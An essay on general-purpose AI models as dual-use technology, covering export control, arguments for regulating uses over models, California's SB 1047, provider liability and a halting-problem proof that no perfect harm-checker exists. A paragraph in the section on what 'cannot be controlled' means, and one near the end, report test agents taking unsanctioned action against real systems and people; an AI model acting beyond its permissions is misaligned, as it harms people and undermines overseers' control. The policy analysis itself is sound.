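# General-purpose AI models as dual-use technology, and whether their computation can be controlled

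## What "dual-use" means and what a general-purpose model is

A dual-use technology has both civil and military uses or, in a broader sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. People have long applied the term to nuclear reactors and research on dangerous germs. Since about 2023 they have also applied it to general-purpose AI models, the systems behind services such as ChatGPT, which can draft a letter, fix a computer program or explain a chemical reaction. They disagree about what the label implies. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, compared a model to a computer or a pen. He argued that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm, so the law should govern how people use models, not how they develop them. The counterargument is that a model, unlike a pen, contains knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.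 It is trained on a large share of what people have written, can pass that knowledge to anyone who asks, and can act when connected to suitable software. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) accordingly places the potential for misuse in the model itself, whether or not the user knows of it.

### Two senses of one word

The older sense of "dual-use" comes from arms control. The US Export Administration Regulations call an item dual-use if it has civil applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear reactors are the textbook case, because they generate electricity but also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, from which a state can build a bomb. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, traced the term in print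 back to 1993, to a passage on weapons of mass destruction whose writers seem to have expected readers to know it already. This export-control sense concerns whether an army or a weapons programme could use an item, not whether that use would be bad.

Biologists gave "dual use" its meaning in research ethics. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council published the Fink Report, which applied the term to research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that someone might turn directly against public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, describes this as a shift from technologies to research, since earlier policy had tried to restrict the movement of materials and equipment, while the new concern was the experiment and its publication. A test case came in 2005,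 when scientists published a reconstruction of the influenza virus that had caused the 1918 pandemic. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that the scientists added a note late in revision to explain that, beyond historical curiosity, they meant the work to help protect the public against future pandemics. Critics worried less about military use than about the possibility that a paper useful to vaccine designers could also help someone start an outbreak.

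Each sense of "dual-use" leads to different controls. Officials who think of dual-use technology as things like reactors control it with lists of goods and border checks. After scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, the response was a research moratorium, a few months of limits on publication, and a freeze on US federal funding that lasted until 2017.

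An item can also be dual-use in one sense but not the other. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a quantum brain scanner that doctors can use to look for blast injuries in service personnel. It is dual-use in the export-control sense because it has both military and civil uses, but it is hard to say whom it harms. A model that writes convincing scam letters can clearly be used for harm, even if it has no military use.

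The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on which dual-use goods to control, covers some software but excludes whatever is "generally available to the public", and the European Union's export regulation does the same, according to the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 policy brief *Double-edged tech*. A model that anyone may download could therefore fall outside these controls, even though its public availability is what would worry a research ethicist most.

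Writers on AI often mix the meanings of "dual-use". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of the risks, defined the term in one sentence as "peaceful and military" and, more generally, "beneficial and harmful". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous abilities to government, acknowledged that the definitions conflict, then borrowed a list of dangerous abilities from a 2023 US executive order.

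### A label that fits everything

In its widest sense, "dual-use" covers almost anything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which is used in at least half of knife crimes but which nobody proposes to treat as a controlled technology. Howard goes further and calls the internet, computers, and pen and paper "dual use". If a pen is dual-use and anyone may make one, then being dual-use is no reason to restrict something, and people who want to restrict models need another reason.

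The objection has some merit, and scholars who want to keep the word have responded by narrowing its meaning. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest reserving it for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, builds a similar threshold into his definition. He says a researcher faces a dual-use problem when a project will probably create or spread knowledge that people could use well or badly, and the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the researcher may go ahead. Either test excludes pens and knives but includes the 1918 virus. Ammonium nitrate, which *Ethical prompting*, an article on dual-use AI systems, gives as an example, is harder to classify because it has ordinary civilian uses but can also serve as an explosive.

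The narrow definition is harder to apply, though, because it includes a threshold of risk. Someone has to estimate how much harm a technology makes possible and how likely that harm is, since the kind of technology it is doesn't settle whether it is dual-use. To call a model dual-use in this sense is to report the result of such an estimate, so the label can't replace the estimate. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens reach a compatible conclusion about quantum technology. They argue that "dual-use" describes the range of a technology's applications, and that it is a mistake to treat that description as a moral verdict.

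"General-purpose" describes how many different tasks a technology can do, and doesn't imply that any of them is military or harmful. Economists have written about "general purpose technologies" since Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the phrase in 1995 for inventions such as the steam engine, according to Joining Dots' *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that treats AI as a tool people can control, gives electricity and the internet as examples. A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose, as a nuclear reactor is, while electricity has a vast range of uses and no one needs a licence to explain to a foreigner how it works.

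Still, generality affects how a technology's civil and military uses relate. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on international security by an OpenAI employee, argues that a general model is easy to adapt from one field to another. An army can use a customer-service model for intelligence analysis, or a diagnostic model for battlefield triage. This reduces what Hickey calls distinguishability, the ease with which outsiders such as rival states can tell civil use from military. Nuclear inspectors can at least account for a reactor's fuel, but an outsider who learns that a ministry has bought access to a language model still knows very little about how the ministry will use it.

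### How developers make a model and how people reach it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), also describes such a model as trained on a large amount of data by "self-supervision", which means that the correct answers used in training come from the data themselves. Other writers call these models foundation models.

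Training a language model starts with a very large body of text and a network of adjustable numbers. Software feeds the network a passage, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the predictions are good. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well, the network must learn some chemistry, which is how one procedure produces so many abilities. Engineers call the number of arithmetic operations the whole process takes "training compute" and measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations). In 2023 Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million.

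The numbers left at the end of training are the weights. They determine what the model does and are stored in computer files, so anyone who has those files can run the model and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, for a much shorter time, on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can be cheap. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Alpaca, a model from a Stanford group that advertised how easily others could reproduce it. Developers also fine-tune their own models, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

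Most people have hosted access to a model rather than a copy of its weights. The model runs on the provider's machines, and users send requests over the internet through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. The alternative is open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. The choice between the two has little to do with what the model can do. OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E through an API, while Stability AI and RunwayML let people download Stable Diffusion, a very similar model. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that using a downloaded model still costs money, because the user has to find the computing power that hosted access normally includes.

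Safeguards are measures that make a model or service refuse or block harmful requests. Developers build some into the model's weights by training it to decline. Others are part of a hosted service, such as a filter that checks requests and answers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy at home does not go through the provider's filter. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means, such as a web search.

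On its own, a model only turns input into output. Howard argues that models "can only calculate numbers" and matter once somebody connects them to a system that does things. An agent scaffold is software that makes this connection. It gives the model a goal, a memory and some tools, then repeatedly carries out the model's output as commands, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next step. With a scaffold, a model that could describe how to search a company's files can search them. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) compares AI to physical tools with many functions, but allows that an expert who takes on highly varied jobs is a better comparison for readers who see AI as an agent. In *Just a metatool?*, the educational technologist Jon Dron distinguishes tools from appliances by who organises the work. He counts a dishwasher as an appliance, unlike a dish sponge, because the machine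 does the washing.

### How export control works

Export control is the main legal instrument governments use to regulate dual-use technology in the civil-military sense. A government publishes a list of items defined by their technical properties, often with a numerical threshold, such as machine tools that cut more finely than a stated tolerance or chips that calculate faster than a stated rate. A firm that wants to export a listed item must first obtain a licence, which officials grant or refuse after asking who the buyer is and what the buyer wants it for. Goods below the threshold usually need no licence. The rules can cover software and technical knowledge as well as hardware. Wassenaar members agree on a common list, but each state writes and enforces its own law.

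The method depends on finding a measurable property that separates the worrying version of a thing from the ordinary one, and it is not obvious what that property would be for a general-purpose model. Training compute is easy to quantify, but it measures the scale of the training run, not whether the buyer runs a hospital or a missile programme. The Centre for Future Generations notes that existing lists cover software for developing weapons, and that it is unclear how they would classify a model that can help with weapons and many other things. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* took cryptography as the nearest precedent because it also consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary hardware, and can both protect and harm people. Chips are easier to regulate because they are physical, officials can trace them, and few firms make the best ones. This makes their manufacture a chokepoint,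 a stage that few actors control and where a government can therefore enforce a rule. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

### What people mean by "cannot be controlled"

People who say that AI cannot be controlled may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

They may mean that nobody can limit what a general machine computes. Howard's example is a computer that its owner could never use to email a blackmail threat. A manufacturer could build one only if it were no longer a general computer. Howard holds that the same is true of a model, since the provider can offer a restricted service, but the full model underneath can still do anything. This claim is about the model's design, so it would hold even if only one copy existed and it were kept in a locked room.

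They may mean instead that nobody can stop copies from spreading. Weights are files, so a thief or a disgruntled employee can copy them. Howard adds that volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, which would make limits on training compute unenforceable too. These claims depend on practical matters, such as how well companies guard their weights and how capable a model pooled home computers can train. Someone can accept that a model has no harmless version and still think that a government could limit how many people have it.

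Or they may mean that the model itself may act against its instructions, so that its own developers and users lose control of it. A licence or a lock on the weights helps little if the model misbehaves in the hands of its lawful owner. Until recently this risk was mostly theoretical. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests of their abilities. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. These tests push models hard, so the count is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary office use.

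## The case that a model is a tool and only its uses should be regulated

Howard wrote his 2023 essay against a particular proposal. A white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, recommended safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models, an authority to enforce them, and perhaps a licence that a company would need before deploying or even training one. Howard set out to review the paper critically and ended up with a case against any law that tries to make the model itself safe. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

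1. A model only calculates, and does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act.
2. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device will never serve a harmful end.
3. A developer can therefore satisfy a law that demands such a guarantee only by keeping the full model from the public and offering a narrow service instead.
4. That leaves the full model with a few companies and governments. If AI becomes very powerful, this is more dangerous than the misuse the law aims to prevent.
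5. So the law should govern what people do with models and leave their development alone.

Howard infers that because a model only calculates, developing one cannot be a harmful activity, since nobody comes to harm until somebody uses it. But this doesn't show that only uses should be regulated. Smallpox virus harms nobody while it stays in a freezer, yet governments restrict who may keep it because they worry about it getting out. Howard can fairly answer that smallpox has very few uses and a model has thousands, but then his whole argument depends on the model's generality. Critics also raise a separate objection, that a model in an agent scaffold acts without a person using its output.

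Howard's point about generality is hard to fault, and some people defend it on mathematical grounds, but it only shows that developers can't guarantee how their models will be used. Howard took literally the white paper's language about ensuring that models serve the public interest, but safety law rarely requires that much. Carmakers have to fit working brakes even though they can't guarantee that no driver will ever hit a pedestrian. A legislator could accept everything Howard says about general-purpose devices and still require developers to test for certain dangers or make some kinds of misuse harder. To rule out such requirements, Howard has to show that they do more harm than good, and for that he relies on his argument about power.

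### What Howard would regulate instead

Howard's main alternative is to hold the person who misuses a tool liable, and not the toolmaker, unless the maker was negligent or "clearly and directly contributed" to the harm. This exception could be large. If a company's own tests showed that its model gives working instructions for making a poison, and the company published the weights anyway, a court might well find it negligent. Developers who expected such a ruling would start testing and restricting their models much as a regulator would have required.

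Howard would also protect the places where harm happens, such as chemical laboratories and benchtop machines that print DNA. He reasons that if an AI system can find a way to exploit such a machine, defenders can use AI to find the weakness too. He concedes that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than policing every computer. He would require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and would require some connections to be audited in advance. He is also willing to have developers publish facts about their models and training data, much as food companies print nutrition labels.

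Much of the European Union's AI Act follows this approach. Gabriele Mazzini, who worked on the law at the European Commission, told a 2024 workshop that it does not regulate AI as such and sets stricter rules for riskier uses, according to notes by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2024). The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and about 90% of its rules concern high-risk uses such as recruitment. Mazzini also mentioned an exception for some models, which face stricter rules because their training compute exceeded a threshold, so the drafters evidently thought that rules on uses were not enough.

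### Harm that the model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position without relying on the idea that a model only calculates. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is urgent and ask the recipient to open an attached file. Nothing in that text is malicious, since colleagues send each other such messages every day. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the criminal never shows to the model. To stop a model from ever writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

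Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of misuse that a model can't detect from the request. A student's homework question looks like anyone else's. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which misleading but true posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. On biological weapons, they argue that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping.

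This argument is stronger than Howard's comparison with a pen because it identifies the missing information and predicts that safeguards will refuse harmless requests and still let harmful ones through. It also explains why better training wouldn't solve the problem. Engineers may one day fix the flaw that lets people trick a model into breaking its rules (jailbreaking), but that wouldn't stop the phisher, who breaks no rule.

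Narayanan and Kapoor admit some of the argument's exceptions. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also listed sexual images made without a person's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They then agreed that this was the same problem as phishing, but noted that many developers refuse to generate any nude images, and considered this a worthwhile tradeoff.

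If refusing a whole category of requests is sometimes justified, the model's ignorance of context doesn't settle whether safeguards belong in the model. It also matters how much useful work the refusal would block. Refusing all email requests would block far too much, while refusing all requests for nude images would block a tolerable amount. For biology, it depends on whether a developer can refuse a narrow set of especially dangerous requests and still allow the rest. The statement that a model must refuse everything "to be sure" leaves out that possibility. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a short reply, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

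Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be placed where attackers use a model's output, though they don't say that safeguards in models are useless. Against phishing, these defences are the email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses that companies have improved over two decades. They also want outside experts to test models to find out what new things attackers can do with them, so that defenders get early warning. Developers have little incentive to run such tests themselves, because they may discover a danger they can't remove and would then have to release the model knowing about it.

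They also want regulators to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. They and their colleagues had found that openly released models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The finding about software flaws covers the models of early 2024. Marginal risk has to be reassessed whenever the tools improve, and that finding could change.

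### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument from misuse to AI policy in general. They reject policies that try to limit who may have powerful models and prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. Their position relies on the claim that society has time to adapt. New AI methods may arrive quickly, they argue, but people feel the effects only after someone has turned a method into a product and organisations have learned to use it, which takes decades.

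Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, economists could hardly find electric power in the productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and the way their employees worked. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. (Those figures are now two years old.)

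Where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption is even slower. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions had relied partly on doctors' own decisions to treat an infection. Failures like this are why regulators examine medical devices before hospitals may use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor want new rules whenever AI is put to another high-stakes use. After automated trading apparently contributed to the sudden stock-market crash of May 2010, regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast, but did not license trading algorithms.

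These examples support the claim about hospitals and factories better than the claim about misuse. A hospital adopts software slowly because it answers to regulators, insurers and patients. A fraudster doesn't have those constraints or need to redesign a factory. If attackers can take up a new model in weeks while defenders take years to change their habits, slow adoption makes the problem worse. Resilience might still be the best policy available, especially if restrictions can't be enforced, but the history of electrification doesn't show that there will be time to build it.

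### Electric motors and California's SB 1047

The dispute reached California's legislature in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

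Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, objected that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. He compared a model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer can put into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were liable whenever someone used a motor to do harm, they would either stop making motors or make them too small to be useful. Howard made the same argument that April, while the bill was before the legislature. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Howard compared the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, and said that only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could afford to make such tools if their creators were liable for misuse.

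The motor comparison explains well why inspectors look at finished machines such as blenders. A motor can fail in very different ways in a blender and in a dialysis machine, so whoever writes safety rules needs to know which machine it is in. CEPA, a think tank, has published a similar argument from history, in which regulators of steam and electricity waited until the dangers of particular applications became visible. But governments did eventually regulate steam boilers themselves, whatever the factory made with the steam, because a boiler can explode in any of its uses. This history suggests that regulating a general-purpose part makes sense when the part itself is dangerous. Ng's comparison depends on models having no such danger, and SB 1047's supporters thought they might. His description of the liability also doesn't fit the final bill well, because the bill required developers to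 take reasonable care against listed catastrophes and did not make them liable for every misuse.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. One of his reasons was similar to Ng's argument. He wrote that the bill took no account of whether anyone would use a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. But he also complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That second complaint is about regulating too few models, so it doesn't support the view that the state should leave models alone. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

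Thresholds like SB 1047's are the weakest part of the case for regulating models. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called 10^26 operations a rather arbitrary number. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why legislators keep using such numbers. The same model can produce unsuitable content in a children's story, invented citations or leaked client secrets in a legal document, and security holes in computer code. A rule for the model has to leave out everything that distinguishes these uses, so it relies on what officials can measure in the model itself, such as its size and training compute. Wang, Selbst and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

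General-purpose models are also hard to test. An examiner can check a program that scores loan applications against whether borrowers later repaid. A general model has no single task, so examiners test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the scores poorly predict how it will perform in a particular job. Wang and colleagues would therefore regulate uses and their effects, and would look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, including barriers to it that have nothing to do with AI. They would still use technical thresholds, but sparingly and only after comparing the alternatives.

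### The fear of concentrated power

Howard argues that people with direct access to a model have more power than those who can only use the service built on it. People inside the company can alter the model for any purpose and use it to build the next one faster. If AI became the most powerful technology in history, they would have an advantage over everyone else, including the governments supposed to regulate them. If people got most of their information through a company's model, that company could also shape what they believe.

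Restriction would also fail to keep the model from the most important people to exclude. Ruthless people could bribe or blackmail an employee for a copy, and ambitious people could seek jobs at the few companies with full access or at the agency that grants licences. Howard expects the companies already in the market to capture that agency. He also worries, following Narayanan and Kapoor, that if everyone depends on a handful of models, everyone will be exposed to the same security flaws and a few firms will decide what counts as acceptable speech.

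Howard argues that if AI stops improving, licensing would be an unnecessary but tolerable nuisance. But if AI keeps improving until it surpasses every earlier technology, he argues, licensing would create an imbalance of power that people might be able to undo only by violence. His argument is therefore strongest when he accepts his opponents' view of how powerful AI will become.

But the same assumption makes open release more frightening. A model that could make a company more powerful than the state could also let one hostile person among millions of users do enormous damage. Howard replies that most people are not hostile, and that the world's security experts and biologists would be better at stopping attacks if they all had the full model. Open-source software is a precedent for this, since most of the web runs on code that anyone can inspect and repair. The precedent applies well to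 software flaws, where a defender can publish a fix and millions of machines can install it within days, but less well to a new disease, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Whether wide access favours defenders probably depends on the kind of harm.

It is also unclear how much of the concentration would come from regulation. Howard lists other causes, including the cost of training, Google's enormous stock of data and its ability to make its own chips, so a licence would strengthen a tendency that already exists. A more specific version of his objection is harder to dismiss. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have spared small developers from its direct duties, but many of them build on open-weight models that large firms give away, and a firm that feared a lawsuit might stop giving them away.

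Liability can concentrate power too. In *The Reverse Spiderman Principle*, the law professor Eugene Volokh warns that making a business such as a landlord, phone company or internet platform responsible for its customers' crimes also gives it power over them. A phone company that had to pay for its callers' frauds would want to listen to the calls. An AI company in that position would have reason to read its customers' conversations and turn away anyone who looked risky.

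### Whether generality excuses the provider

Defenders of AI companies sometimes argue that a provider shouldn't answer for what customers do with its model, because the model is a general-purpose technology. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies* (2024), find this argument intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it isn't clear why a technology's good uses should cancel its provider's responsibility for the bad ones. Selling thousands of harmless things doesn't excuse a hardware shopkeeper who sells an axe to a man who has just announced whom he means to kill with it. Grimmelmann and Widder conclude that the argument is persuasive only in some circumstances, and they identify six factors that explain when.

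In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided that Sony was not liable when owners of its video recorders copied television programmes, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful uses. A pen, a web browser and any general-purpose model all pass that test easily, so it can't distinguish between them. Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper also argue that a model is unlike a video recorder. A recorder copies whatever is on the tape, but a model is better at producing some things than others, and the developer's choices about training data and system design affect which.

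The four other questions in the table below do distinguish the cases. They draw on these copyright disputes and on Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of misuse, and are not Grimmelmann and Widder's six factors.

| | Pen | Web browser | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider notice a particular misuse? | No | Rarely | Often, because requests pass through its machines | No, once a user runs a private copy |
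| Can it stop one user without affecting the rest? | No | Hardly | Yes, by closing the account | No, though it could have chosen hosted access |
| Did its choices shape the content that comes out? | No | Very little, since other people write the pages | Yes, through training and filters | Yes, until someone else fine-tunes the model |
| How much does it add to what a wrongdoer could do anyway? | Almost nothing | Little, since other browsers exist | Depends on the misuse | Depends on the misuse and on which models are already public |

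A company that hosts a model has a much weaker excuse for its customers' misuse than a pen maker does, because it shaped what the model produces, can watch for abuse and can cut off an abuser. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They regard being able to monitor requests as a notable safety advantage of hosted models, and they point out that catching abusers afterwards is much easier than building a model that refuses them. An investigator can study hundreds of requests from one account, whereas a safeguard has to judge each request by itself. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open-weight or not, to monitor for misuse and report it.

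Open-weight models are harder to classify. After release, the developer knows as little about its users as a pen maker does, and can do as little about them. But it chose to give up that knowledge and control when it could test the model and foresee some of its uses. If legal responsibility depended only on what a provider can do at the moment of harm, a company could escape it by publishing its weights. Basing responsibility on the decision to publish would mean regulating the release of models, which Howard wanted to avoid, although his exception for negligent makers could allow it.

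Another weakness of punishing only users is that victims bear the loss when the user can't pay damages. Spier and Van Loo (2025) reject the economic case for shielding internet platforms from liability, partly because many of the people who do harm through them are "judgment-proof", meaning they couldn't pay if they lost in court. A lawsuit also can't reach a swindler abroad or someone prepared to die in an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the unfairness. They say that developers profit from the good uses of AI and should bear some of the cost of the bad ones, but that the law has no tool to make them do so.

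Some on their side of the debate think the law already has tools for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on lawmakers' responses to new technology from the printing press to ChatGPT, defends the general rules of the common law and warns that special statutes protect established firms from competitors. This is an argument against an AI licensing law, but not for holding only users responsible, because manufacturers can also be liable for negligence under the common law. When American manufacturers have escaped liability, it has often been because legislators exempted them. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, lists liability waivers for COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and internet communications. These waivers may have been good policy, but they show that exempting manufacturers is often a decision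 to favour an industry, and legislators would have to defend that decision for AI on its merits.

### What its defenders said in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view as AI systems have begun to do more on their own. In February, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported on a paper the two wrote with others about testing AI agents. The paper proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets a task right nine times out of ten may still be useless to a bank if nobody can predict when it will fail. In June their newsletter still described AI as ["transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence"]. Wang and colleagues made their case for regulating uses in March of the same year.

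These arguments predate the July 2026 reports that agents had acted without permission against real systems during tests. The reports do little to weaken the argument about phishing, which concerns people who misuse a model that is working properly. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that their reasoning applied less strongly to accidents. The incidents more directly challenge their *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that people and organisations will keep control of systems far more advanced than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor said they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, and agents that go beyond their instructions are the sort of evidence against which this prediction should be tested.

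## The argument that a general-purpose machine cannot be limited to harmless computation

Howard calls AI models "general-purpose computing devices". Programmers have long argued that nobody can build a computer that runs every useful program but no harmful one. They draw practical reasons from the music and film industries' attempts to stop copying, and can also cite a mathematical proof. If this argument also applies to AI models, nobody could comply with a law that requires models to be harmless.

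### Wheels, cars and computers

The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow gave a well-known version of the argument in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2011 (Doctorow, 2011). He starts from lawmakers' rule of thumb that they can usually remove a feature from a complicated, specialised machine and leave the rest useful. They might well agree to ban hands-free phones in cars, for example, since a car without a phone is still a car. But they would refuse to pass a law about wheels to stop bank robbers from driving away, because a wheel has no features to remove and nobody knows how to make one that works for everyone except bank robbers.

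This rule misleads people when they apply it to computers. A spreadsheet is a list of instructions, and the hardware carries them out with the same few operations it uses for every other program. An engineer who removed those operations to prevent spreadsheets would disable every other program too. Because a spreadsheet looks like a feature of the computer, people can wrongly assume that a computer without spreadsheets would be as easy to make as a car without a phone.

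Doctorow argues that a computer sold to run only approved programs, such as a games console, is still "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". The maker has added software that watches what the owner does and blocks some of it, but the hardware could still run any program. He contrasts this with an electric motor, the device to which Andrew Ng later compared AI models, because nobody worries that a motor built into a blender will be used for another job, such as washing dishes.

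Doctorow's evidence comes from copyright. A company that wants to rent out a film for a day has to encrypt the file, stop the customer from saving the decrypted version, hide the key, and stop anyone who finds the key from telling others. A 1996 treaty led to laws against extracting and publishing such secrets, but copying kept getting easier. Attempts to prevent copying also harmed people who had copied nothing. Sony shipped 6 million audio CDs with software that installed itself on customers' computers, shut down programs that tried to read the sound files, and hid itself from the owner.

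Doctorow therefore argues both that control is impossible and that attempting it does harm. A maker can restrict a computer only by giving someone other than the owner power over it, and whoever has that power can use it for other purposes. A school district near Philadelphia gave its pupils laptops with remote surveillance software and, Doctorow says, photographed the pupils thousands of times, at home as well as at school. He admits that some future programs will "freak me out", and mentions designs for automatic weapons and for machines that assemble organisms. But he expects bans on particular programs to be "wholly ineffective" against those too.

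### One machine for every program

Doctorow's point about hardware rests on a discovery Alan Turing made in the 1930s. Turing imagined a machine with a fixed number of internal states, an endless tape divided into squares, and a head that reads one square at a time. A table of rules defines each machine. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state.

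Turing showed that a single Turing machine can do the work of all the others. This universal machine reads a coded description of another machine from its tape, along with that machine's input, then follows the description and produces the same result. The description is what people now call a program. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A universal machine can therefore run any program, given enough tape and time.

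A universal machine can be simple. In 2009 Neary and Woods published one with 15 states and two symbols, whose rules fit in a table of 30 entries. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) cites Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, a pencil and a rubber is in effect a universal machine. By that standard, Howard's pen is part of a universal machine whenever someone uses it to do sums.

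Universality by itself is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a device is. A universal machine does nothing until somebody supplies a program, and its universality doesn't make the right program easier to find. Forecasting how a gas would drift over a city, for example, requires a program that models wind, which a blank computer doesn't contain.

### Why nobody can build a perfect harm-checker

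Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can take any program and any input, always finish its inspection, and always determine correctly whether the program would do harm. A computer that can run any program therefore cannot rely on a perfect check to refuse the harmful ones before running them. The proof builds on Turing's halting problem, the task of determining for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

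No procedure solves the halting problem. Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program will eventually stop or loop for ever. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, loops for ever if H predicts that P will stop, and stops if H predicts that P will loop for ever. H is wrong about P either way, so it doesn't solve the problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm-checker would do what H cannot:

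1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists.
2. Choose any program T and any input for it. Running T hurts nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on that input and then, if T stops, carries out an action known to harm people.
4. The new program does harm if T stops. If T runs for ever, it never reaches the harmful action.
5. Give the new program to the checker without running it. The checker answers "harmful" if T stops and "harmless" if T doesn't.
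6. The checker has now determined whether T stops. It could do the same for every program and input, which would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve that problem, a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

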